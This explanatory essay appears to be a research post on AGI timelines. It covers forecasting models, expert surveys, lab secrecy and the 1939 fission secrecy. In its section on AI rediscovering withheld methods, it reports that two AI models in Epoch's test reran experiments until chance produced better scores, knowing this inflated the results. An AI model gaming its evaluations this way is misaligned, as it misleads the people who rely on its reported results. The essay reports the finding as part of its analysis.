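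Over the following year, models improved enormously but still handled some ordinary work badly, which fits both halves of that statement. Sutskever's opinion deserves attention because he did as much as anyone to establish scaling, though his company also needs investors to believe that research matters more than having the largest computers. When Patel asked how a model might learn to generalise as people do, Sutskever said there was probably a way but he could not discuss it freely. So an idea missing from the public literature may exist inside a company, at least as an untested proposal.

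### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes starts from the one system known to learn this well. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, which together form a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts with very little knowledge. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors had needed on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories contradict one another. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that could do everything the cortex does.

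The brain is strong evidence that an algorithm can learn from far less text than an LLM needs. Byrnes adds that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one together, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, while an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. The evidence that the algorithm is simple is weaker. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. Only part of that concerns the brain, but even a small part could hold the many separate ideas that Benson-Tilsen expects. The cortex also doesn't rule out other routes to AGI.

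Byrnes guesses that AGI based on this algorithm could run on something like one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computing power developers used to train LLMs in 2022. He bases this on uncertain estimates of what the brain computes. He also thinks that getting from the first version that seems relevant to AGI to one far more capable than people would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most three years for ten researchers. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

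The 0 to 30 person-years do not include discovering the algorithm, which Byrnes expects to be hard. He argues that LLMs become useful early by imitating people and then struggle to go much further, while a brain-like system would have to learn almost everything for itself. AlphaZero also learned from scratch, and once it could play as well as a good human, it needed little extra work to become far better. The comparison is less convincing for science or business, where it may take months to find out whether a system was right.

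Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could still be undiscovered despite its value. He lists late inventions such as the wheeled suitcase and points out that mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame. A proof might be short and elegant and still take a very long time to find. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from coincidences, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

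Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, Byrnes's example partly supports his argument and partly undermines it. If Claude and Alpöge succeeded mainly by combining existing methods, a solution can be available for years without brilliant people finding it. But Byrnes also expected LLMs to help find the new algorithm only as ordinary research tools, and Claude contributed much more than that to the proof. Ideas that deep may no longer require a long human struggle. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on a different proof without AI and had not finished it when Alpöge announced his.

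Byrnes had already softened his claim that LLMs would plateau. In early 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he should not have said this, since chess engines also keep getting better at chess. He admitted some surprise at what LLMs could do but still thought they would never match the brain in certain respects, especially on work unlike anything in their training data. This position is more defensible but harder to test unless he names the work in advance.

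AI systems may find it harder to discover the brain's algorithm than to prove a theorem. When Claude works on a long proof, Lean can check each intermediate step, even if the proof is far from finished. But a researcher with half of a new learning algorithm can only run it and see how well it learns. Byrnes expects such a system to look unimpressive until shortly before it surpasses people, so its early scores would be a poor guide to its potential.

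## Putting numbers on the uncertainty

Two people can agree that AGI needs at least one new idea and still disagree about when it will arrive. Someone who thinks one idea is missing may expect it to be found within a few years, while someone who thinks six are missing may expect to wait decades. Both can state their views more precisely by dividing 100% probability among the possible numbers of missing ideas, including zero.

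Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone gives a 20% probability to AGI needing no new ideas, 30% to one, 30% to three and 20% to six. The 20% is not her probability that AGI will arrive soon, because even if existing ideas are sufficient, someone would still have to find the right combination of them, pay for the computing power and build the system.

### Ideas that arrive one after another

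Turning the number of missing ideas into a date requires a guess about how fast people find them. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen suggests starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution gives the chance that a certain number of events, such as telephone calls, have happened by a certain time, if they come at random moments but at a steady average rate. Here the events are discoveries of ideas, and "mixture" means averaging the results for different numbers of missing ideas, using the weights above.

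If a new idea arrives every m years on average, the chance that at least k ideas arrive within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where x = t/m

Here x is the average number of ideas that arrive in t years. The part after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than k arrive. At one idea every three years, six years bring two ideas on average, so x is 2. The chance that none arrives is 14%, which leaves 86% if one idea is missing. If three are missing, the chances of getting none, one or two are 14%, 27% and 27%, which leaves 32%. If six are missing, the chance of finding them all is about 2%. With the weights above, the overall chance of having every necessary idea within six years is

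0.20 × 100% + 0.30 × 86% + 0.30 × 32% + 0.20 × 2% ≈ 56%

More than a third of that comes from the weight on zero. The pace is as much a guess as the weights, and changing it alone moves the result a long way:

| Missing ideas | One idea every 6 years | One idea every 3 years | One idea every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| Three | 8% | 32% | 76% |
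| Six | under 1% | 2% | 21% |
| Weighted average | 41% | 56% | 77% |

The number of missing ideas and the pace of finding them must be counted in the same unit. Benson-Tilsen counts ideas on the scale of gradient descent, which are rare. Demski counts changes in training such as the move to reasoning models, and sees one about every two years. If one change of that size was missing in mid-2025, the formula gives a 92% chance of finding it by mid-2030. If two were missing, the chance of finding both is 71%. Yet by the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his estimate of the chance of AI that does almost anything better than people by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. He must therefore have thought it quite likely that two such changes would not be enough. He also said that he would put the chance no higher than 10% with scaling alone, even with 568 times as much computing power for training.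 So at least two-thirds of his final estimate depended on developers finding something new.

The model assumes that ideas arrive at a steady rate. Benson-Tilsen proposes correcting for this by adjusting the timescale for the number of people doing original research. If their number doubled and each was as productive as before, one year would count as two. He doubts that extra people help this much, because many newcomers think alike and work on existing ideas, and because some insights have to come before others.

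The model gives too low a chance of success when the ideas do not depend on one another. Suppose six teams look for different ideas, and each team has an 86% chance of finding its idea within six years. If their results are independent, the chance that all six succeed in that time is 42%, compared with 2% when the ideas come in a single stream.

AI systems could also change the pace of the search for new ideas partway through. If they doubled it from the start, the illustrative 56% would become 77%, but nobody has measured how much they speed it up. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic was for benchmark scores, which can rise quickly while an important idea is still missing.

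### Benson-Tilsen's own probabilities

In 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published estimates that he stressed were rough guesses. He gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance of arriving in the 45 or so years after that, with a median of about 2075. He had raised the first figure to allow for his own model being wrong. He also left some probability for much later dates, since AGI might be extremely hard, civilisation might collapse, or people might agree not to build it. In the 2025 debate, he gave the AI companies' current kind of work a less than 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

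The Erlang formula comes close to his 2023 figures if two ideas are missing and one is found every 31 years on average, which gives a median wait of 52 years and a 6% chance of success in the first 12 years. Six missing ideas, found at an average of one every nine years, give about the same median but a chance of well under 1% in the first 12 years. We can therefore infer little from a forecaster's median date about how many ideas she thinks are missing.

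Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to give a probability, partly because a single figure mixes things he has thought about with things he hasn't, such as how many people will be doing original research in 15 years. This is a good reason to state the number of ideas and the pace separately, so that someone else can accept one guess and replace the other.

### Estimating from the age of a method

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate when the next big advance will come without guessing how often ideas arrive. The law is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects another advance of that size in about nine years.

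The rule follows if the present is a random moment in the method's reign. Suppose the method has stood for a years and will last T years in total. The fraction of its reign that is already over, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within t years if T is no more than a + t, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t), or

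P(successor within t years) = t / (a + t)

For the transformer, this gives a 25% chance (3/12) within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Modern deep learning is about 16 years old, so the chance of an equally large advance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander argues that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should not feel safe, because even an advance as large as deep learning has a real chance of arriving by the early 2030s.

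The answer depends heavily on the method one picks. Reasoning training is about two years old, so the formula gives it a 60% chance of being succeeded within three years. For neural networks, which are about 70 years old, the chance is 4%. For a method invented this morning, the formula predicts immediate replacement, which is absurd. A successor also may not be the last advance needed for AGI. If three advances as large as the transformer are missing, the 25% is at best the chance of getting the first of them within three years.

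Growth in research also changes the result. If research effort has grown by 20% a year and continues to, the next three years will contain almost as much work as the past nine. Measuring the transformer's age in work instead of years raises the chance of a successor within three years from 25% to 47%. However, the easiest discoveries may already have been made, which would lower that chance. Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel out, so advances come at a fairly constant rate. But because AI research has grown unusually fast and AI systems are starting to contribute, he expects the wait to be shorter than the rule implies.

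Alexander prefers to extrapolate the progress of LLMs rather than use this rule, because he thinks a new paradigm would probably take over where LLMs stopped and improve at the same rate. The AI Futures team, which wrote *AI 2027*, also extrapolates trends. Its original model used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team's timelines have become slightly shorter. Extrapolation works if any missing ideas arrive in time to keep the trend going. Anyone who expects a gap before they arrive has to add that delay to the forecast.

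### What the surveys asked

A survey can ask whether current methods are enough to build AGI or when AGI will arrive, and readers often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about methods in a survey that received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, although the headline mentions only language models.

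This is evidence against a high probability that no ideas are missing, but weaker evidence than it looks. "Unlikely" could mean 30% or 3%. A respondent could also think that scaling will fail even though every necessary idea already exists. Among those who answered AAAI's questions about reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Symbolic techniques are decades old, so someone who wants to combine them with neural networks may think the field needs a new combination of known ideas. The survey also came out in March 2025, before most of the results that have strengthened the case for present methods.

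The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 about when AGI might arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

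The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates, including 2050, assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Experts therefore consider AGI as likely as not by the late 2050s, rather than by 2050. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

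In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say that each of several scenarios best matched the world of 2030. It first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of her fellow panelists to call it rapid, without giving rapid progress a 25% chance. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out the problem.

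AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, found that the wording of a question can change the answer by decades. Its 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the combined answers reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be fairly close. The gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording.

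### Who answers, whom they follow and how well they forecast

The people who answer a survey may not be the best informed. Of the respondents to AAAI's survey, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Companies carry out the largest training runs, so their researchers see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to be optimistic.

A median also hides how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who adopts the median and ignores the disagreement will be too confident.

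Agreement can mislead as well, because forecasters copy one another. Demski admitted that his forecasts depended on whom he had talked to most recently. His median estimate put superintelligence decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo. If ten people take their estimate from the same friend, a survey counts that friend's opinion ten times. Benson-Tilsen worries about this, and has noticed that people who expect AGI soon give him very different reasons. That could mean that many arguments support the same conclusion, or that people adopt the conclusion first and find a reason afterwards. Forecasters can reduce the problem by writing down their own estimates before they look at anyone else's.

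Experts appear to have underestimated recent progress on at least one benchmark. In the survey that began in April 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

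This is a reason to move experts' dates somewhat earlier, though a single benchmark is weak evidence. It is even weaker evidence about whether AGI requires an idea no one has had yet, because a forecaster can underestimate how far present methods will go and still be right that they will stop short of AGI.

### Observations that should change the estimate

An estimate is more useful if the forecaster decides in advance what would change it. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what they would predict about future acceleration and its effects on society, given certain hypothetical results. In *AI Timelines*, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil also put numbers on how various milestones would change their forecasts. All three would expect AGI substantially sooner if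 AI became much better at transferring what it had learned, for example from one genre of video game to another.

Benson-Tilsen has named several things that would surprise him. One is a model that performs like the LLMs of its time after training on 300 times less data, a figure he later thought should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000. The model would not count if it had learned by copying the internal workings of a large one. A commenter suggested testing whether an AI that had never seen human mathematics could solve more than 95% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, starting only from the axioms of set theory. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be astonishing, but he was much less sure that a result above 25% would be.

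The table adds observations that follow from the evidence on present methods.

| Observation | How the estimate should move |
|---|---|
| A model learns as much as a leading LLM from about a thousandth of the data, without copying another model | Fewer missing ideas |
| An AI with no access to human mathematics solves nearly all Olympiad problems from basic axioms | Fewer missing ideas |
| A model trained on one kind of task quickly learns a very different kind | Fewer missing ideas |
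| A laboratory correctly predicts, several models in a row, which new abilities will appear, including some that no program can grade | More weight on zero |
| Experts accept most of the papers that AI agents write on unpublished research questions | Faster pace |
| Models keep improving on checkable tasks but still design poor experiments | Less weight on zero |
| Growth in computing power slows and no AGI has appeared | More missing ideas |
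| Another benchmark with checkable answers reaches 100% | Little change |

How far a result should shift someone's estimate depends on how much more likely that result is under one view than under another. A single surprising result should rarely take someone from doubt to near certainty. For example, if a result is twice as likely when no ideas are missing as when some are, the odds that none are missing double from 20:80 to 40:80, which raises the weight on that view from 20% to 33%. With the other weights reduced in proportion, the illustrative chance of having every idea within six years rises from 56% to 63%.

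Time passing without AGI is also evidence. Demski expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after about 2030, because spending on computing power can't keep growing at its present rate, and because failure by then would count against deep learning. Benson-Tilsen asks why the fall should be so sudden, when AGI might need only a little more work on the methods. In the illustrative model, the change is gradual. For simplicity, this assumes that developers build AGI as soon as they have all the ideas. If six years pass without AGI, at least one idea must have been missing at the start, and probably more than one, but people will probably have found some of them in the meantime. The chance of success in the next six years is then 47%, compared with 56% for the first six.

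## Finding out who holds unpublished methods and how long they stay secret

Forecasts like these use only public evidence. If a company has privately found an idea that everyone else thinks is still missing, AGI is closer than that evidence suggests, and a researcher who publishes the same idea tells that company nothing new. To judge what her paper would add, she has to guess what others know but haven't published.

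### Whether a group could hold a recipe privately

One group could hold a complete recipe for AGI, but it's more likely that several groups hold different parts. Suppose AGI needs three further ideas and three companies have each found a different one. Existing ideas would then be enough to build AGI, but no one would have all of them. If one company published its idea, the other two would each have two of the three. A group could also have every idea without realising it, because it had not yet combined them or tried them at a large enough scale.

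How well such a group could hide depends on how much equipment the recipe needs. If Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like AGI could run on about one gaming graphics card, ten people in a rented office could be close to building one without anyone noticing. A recipe that needs tens of thousands of chips is useful only to organisations that outsiders already watch.

Claims to hold unpublished ideas are hard to check. In 2025, Ilya Sutskever declined to tell Dwarkesh Patel how models might learn to generalise as people do, explaining that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He may have had a method that worked in small experiments, an untested proposal, or only a hunch about where to look. The head of a company whose value rests on its ideas would probably refuse in all three cases. If he had a 90% chance of refusing with a working method and an 80% chance with only a hunch,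 his refusal would raise the odds of a method over a hunch by just an eighth. Investors had valued his company at $32 billion that April, before it had a product, but they may have been trusting his record rather than a result they had seen.

Sutskever could make his claim partly checkable by depositing a sealed, dated description of the idea. French physicists working on nuclear chain reactions did this at the Academy of Sciences in Paris in October 1939, and the Academy opened the envelope after the war. Once opened, a sealed description can prove that someone had the idea by that date, but until then outsiders can't tell whether the idea works.

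### What outsiders can infer

A company's products show only the minimum it knows, and they always show it late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Published results sometimes reveal more than products do. OpenAI, for example, published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. In *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, John Hammersley (2026) argues that unreleased models give researchers inside AI companies a significant advantage over everyone else. But results like the manuscripts don't show whether the model that produced them relies on a new idea.

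Hiring and fundraising show what a company is trying. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build AMI Labs, which works on "world models", systems that predict what will happen next in the physical world. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion and hired researchers from Meta, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. Outsiders therefore know that LeCun has the money to try his general approach, which he published in 2022, but they don't know which parts of it work. In June 2026, he told an audience that no "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive the next year.

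Hiring also spreads secrets, because new employees remember which experiments failed at their old laboratory, even though they may not legally hand over its files. California, where many of the laboratories are, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. In June 2025 Meta hired Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Companies now release some measures of their internal work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated with figures to October, estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46%. The median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at public prices. OpenAI also published its models' perplexity over time and, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*, called on other companies to do the same. These figures help outsiders judge how fast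 OpenAI is moving, but they reveal almost nothing about how it trains its models.

Other information gets out without the company's consent. GPT-4's design may have reached the public this way. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were the details, including about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. OpenAI has never confirmed them. The Information later reported that GPT-6 Astra reuses its layers, which OpenAI has not confirmed either. That report revealed even less about how to build a model, because Geiping and colleagues had published a similar design in 2025. It did suggest that a leading company might think the method worth using at full scale.

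Some leaks never reach the public. Mondaq's *AI Trade Secrets On Trial* describes the conviction of a former Google engineer who downloaded thousands of confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure while secretly working with technology ventures connected to China. In the autumn of 2026, thezvi's newsletter briefly mentioned two other incidents. OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug (*AI #190*), and security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software (*AI #192*). Though the newsletter gives little detail, these incidents suggest that a foreign intelligence service can know a method that is still secret from the public. There may be other cases, since we only hear about the spies who get caught.

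Silence is the hardest sign to interpret, because a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a topic may have found something, given up, or adopted a publication rule that applies to all its research. The last explanation has become much more likely since 2023.

### How laboratories stopped publishing methods

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its number of layers, the amount of training text and the mix of sources it came from. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 ran to about 100 pages and gave none of these. OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method because of competition and safety. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so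 openly.

Google DeepMind, whose parent company had published the transformer, also became more secretive, but more gradually. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, after speaking to seven current and former researchers, that the laboratory held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that staff often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One current researcher could not imagine it releasing the transformer paper now. DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year, so counting them would not have revealed the change. A six-month delay matters more in AI than in most sciences because six months is a large part of the time a leading model keeps its lead.

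Researchers who set out to challenge the large companies have had similar reasons to keep quiet. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reported in March 2026 that AMI Labs planned to prioritise releasing open-source code. By September, TechCrunch was describing secrecy at world-model companies, including AMI Labs. A company can release code for finished work and still say nothing about its next experiment. But secrecy at these companies matters more to anyone looking for a missing idea, because the companies are exploring approaches that the rest of the field is not.

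### How DeepSeek matched o1 in 130 days

The retreat from publishing would matter most if secrets lasted a long time, but the clearest recent case suggests that some do not. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. It solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics competition, while GPT-4o, the company's previous flagship, solved 12%. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It didn't publish the algorithm, the training problems or the form of the reward. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

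Outsiders had to guess the rest, and many suspected that OpenAI scored every step of the model's reasoning, or searched through a tree of possible steps as a chess program does. On 20 November the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

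The method was simpler than many people had expected. DeepSeek began with a large base model, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of different answers. A program gave each answer a reward, r, which counted equally whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was laid out in the required format. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

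advantage of answer i = (r_i − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Ignoring format, suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write the answers with positive advantages and less likely to write the others, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Earlier methods usually trained a second large network to estimate how good an answer would be. DeepSeek used the group average instead, which saved a lot of memory.

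With this training alone, a version called R1-Zero went from solving 16% of the competition problems to 71%. Without being shown how to reason, it learned to write much longer answers, check its work and go back when something looked wrong. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 good reasoning examples, added 200,000 on other subjects, trained on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 solved 80% of the competition problems, about the same as the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

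DeepSeek also reported that it had tried scoring individual steps and searching through a tree of them, but neither had worked well at scale. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar method the same week that used neither technique. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned a number game, for less than $30.

OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied deliberately copying o1's reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden anyway, but accepted that its base model's training data probably included AI-written text from the web. Some copying may have helped DeepSeek, but it would not explain why the method worked for others.

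The 130 days run from OpenAI's announcement to DeepSeek's paper, so they leave out the time OpenAI kept the method secret before announcing o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was excited about a project called Q*, and in July 2024 that Q* had become a reasoning project called Strawberry. If that work led to o1, OpenAI kept at least part of the method from the public for about 14 months. DeepSeek had published the group-comparison algorithm in February 2024, before OpenAI's announcement, and might have reached R1 without o1.

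### Why showing that something works helps others find it

OpenAI hid the method, but competitors still learned from its announcement that reinforcement learning could produce much better reasoning and that the gains continued with more computing power. Knowing this changes how a research team treats its own failures. Suppose a team thinks a proposed kind of training has a 20% chance of being workable and that, if it is, each attempt has a 25% chance of succeeding. After five failures, the chance that it is workable falls to about 6%, and a sensible manager moves the team to something else. If a competitor has shown that it works, the five failures mean only that the team has not yet found the right version, and five more attempts have a 76% chance of producing at least one success.

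A demonstration also helps people outside the team. Investors will pay for a method they know can work, and engineers can tell when they are close by comparing their results with the competitor's. A demonstration helps less when the result has many possible explanations. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, other laboratories could not tell whether to look for a new training method or buy more chips. OpenAI had narrowed the search much more with o1 by naming reinforcement learning and publishing the charts.

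This limits what a laboratory gains by keeping a method secret while selling the product. It can keep the product secret too, but then it earns nothing from customers.

### What the lag of open models measures

Epoch AI has estimated how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. Ben Cottier and colleagues, in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), found gaps of 5 to 22 months on individual benchmarks and about 15 months in the computing power used for training. In October 2025, Epoch used its combined capabilities index to estimate an average gap of about three months. The two results use different measures, so the smaller gap in 2025 does not prove that open developers were catching up that quickly.

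An open developer may know every method that a closed one uses and still trail it for lack of chips, so a lag of three months to two years does not show that secrets last that long. If two companies use identical methods but one has four times as much computing power, and both increase their computing power fourfold a year, the smaller one will always be a year behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was access to advanced chips rather than money.

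The gap can also hide missing knowledge. By distilling a stronger model, a company can match much of its performance without learning how its developer trained it. Some methods save money without raising scores, so a closed laboratory could be years ahead on cost without the lead showing in benchmark results. Measuring a lag in knowledge would require knowing when each laboratory first used a method internally, which laboratories rarely disclose.

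### Whether AI systems can rediscover withheld methods

If AI systems could work out a withheld method, the method would stay secret only until someone used one to search for it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, expects something like this. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*, a repost of a Japanese business article, reports that he said in a talk released on 13 November 2026 that confidentiality would no longer protect organisations as well as it had. A competitor would not need to steal a technique that its AI could find independently.

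In an early example from biology, Google's AI "co-scientist" took two days in February 2025 to propose an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent about a decade establishing the same explanation and had not yet published it. But the system had access to an earlier paper by the group that contained much of the answer, and Penadés later said that everything had been published, in separate pieces. The case shows that a partial publication can reveal more than its authors expect when an AI system reads it.

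In Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested rediscovery in AI research itself. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. (GPUs are the chips developers use to train models.) Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

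Sol recovered 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that came only from rerunning near-identical experiments. Sol also seems to have achieved its gain by copying older methods it knew. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran their experiments until chance produced a better score, and their notes show they knew this would inflate the results.

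Newer models whose training data probably covered SDPO did better but still fell short, as did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. In this case, publishing the method was not enough for an AI system to reproduce its full benefit. Li and colleagues' agent reproduced papers more successfully, but it could also learn from the code of related papers.

A second experiment, reported in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, gave a very different result. Eighteen models tried to train a small language model in fewer steps, again without the internet. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5, which had gained nothing in Epoch's test, got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. The agents knew that a better method existed, which Epoch's task did not specifically tell them, but it probably mattered more that trials on a small model are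 quick and that the winning improvements all resembled published ones. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

Achiam's prediction therefore seems right for methods that combine known parts and show their value in a cheap experiment. Secrets that depend on a new idea, or that show their value only at large scale, looked much safer in October 2026. Epoch's test covers one technique and two models, so it could easily be too pessimistic. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) removed the proposed methods from five published papers and left the data and scoring programs in place. Repeating such tests on each new generation of models could show how quickly the set of safer secrets is shrinking.

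Better research agents would also weaken secrecy unevenly. The companies with the strongest models and the most chips would rediscover each other's methods first, while a university or a smaller country might fall further behind.

### Secrecy about fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced a similar choice just before the Second World War, and historians know what each side did with what it learned. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons, those could split further atoms, and the energy would grow enormously. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and they published the result in January. Nobody yet knew whether the splitting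 released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going.

Szilard wanted physicists outside Germany to keep secret whether uranium fission released neutrons. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to warn Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team was working on the same question, that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. In March Szilard and Walter Zinn at Columbia University detected the neutrons, and so did a group there led by Enrico Fermi. Fermi disliked secrecy, but both groups asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers back. Meanwhile, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published their evidence of the neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March, without saying how many there were.

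At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf, working with Szilard, cabled Paris to propose that everyone withhold further results. British physicists seemed willing to join. Joliot-Curie's team answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since the American press had already reported related work. They also believed in open science and did not want to lose a race. On 22 April they published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is closer to 2.5, but either figure would make a chain reaction plausible. The Columbia groups had given up on withholding results and published their papers a week earlier.

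Governments noticed within days. On 22 April the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the German education ministry about possible uses of uranium, and on 24 April Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German army about a possible new explosive. The ministry held its first meeting on uranium on 29 April. In Britain, George Thomson began trying to get uranium for experiments. The timing suggests that the publications prompted at least some of this. But German scientists had discovered fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves soon afterwards, so Szilard's proposal would probably have delayed them by months at most.

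Secrecy worked better the following year, once war had started and fewer people needed persuading. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough to work. Szilard, who had realised that traces of boron spoiled ordinary graphite, pressed Fermi not to publish, and this time Fermi agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in January 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples were impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water from Norway, which was scarce even before Allied sabotage and bombing reduced the supply. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because Germany never put large resources into a bomb, and some of its scientists suspected the impurity but thought purer graphite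 would cost too much.

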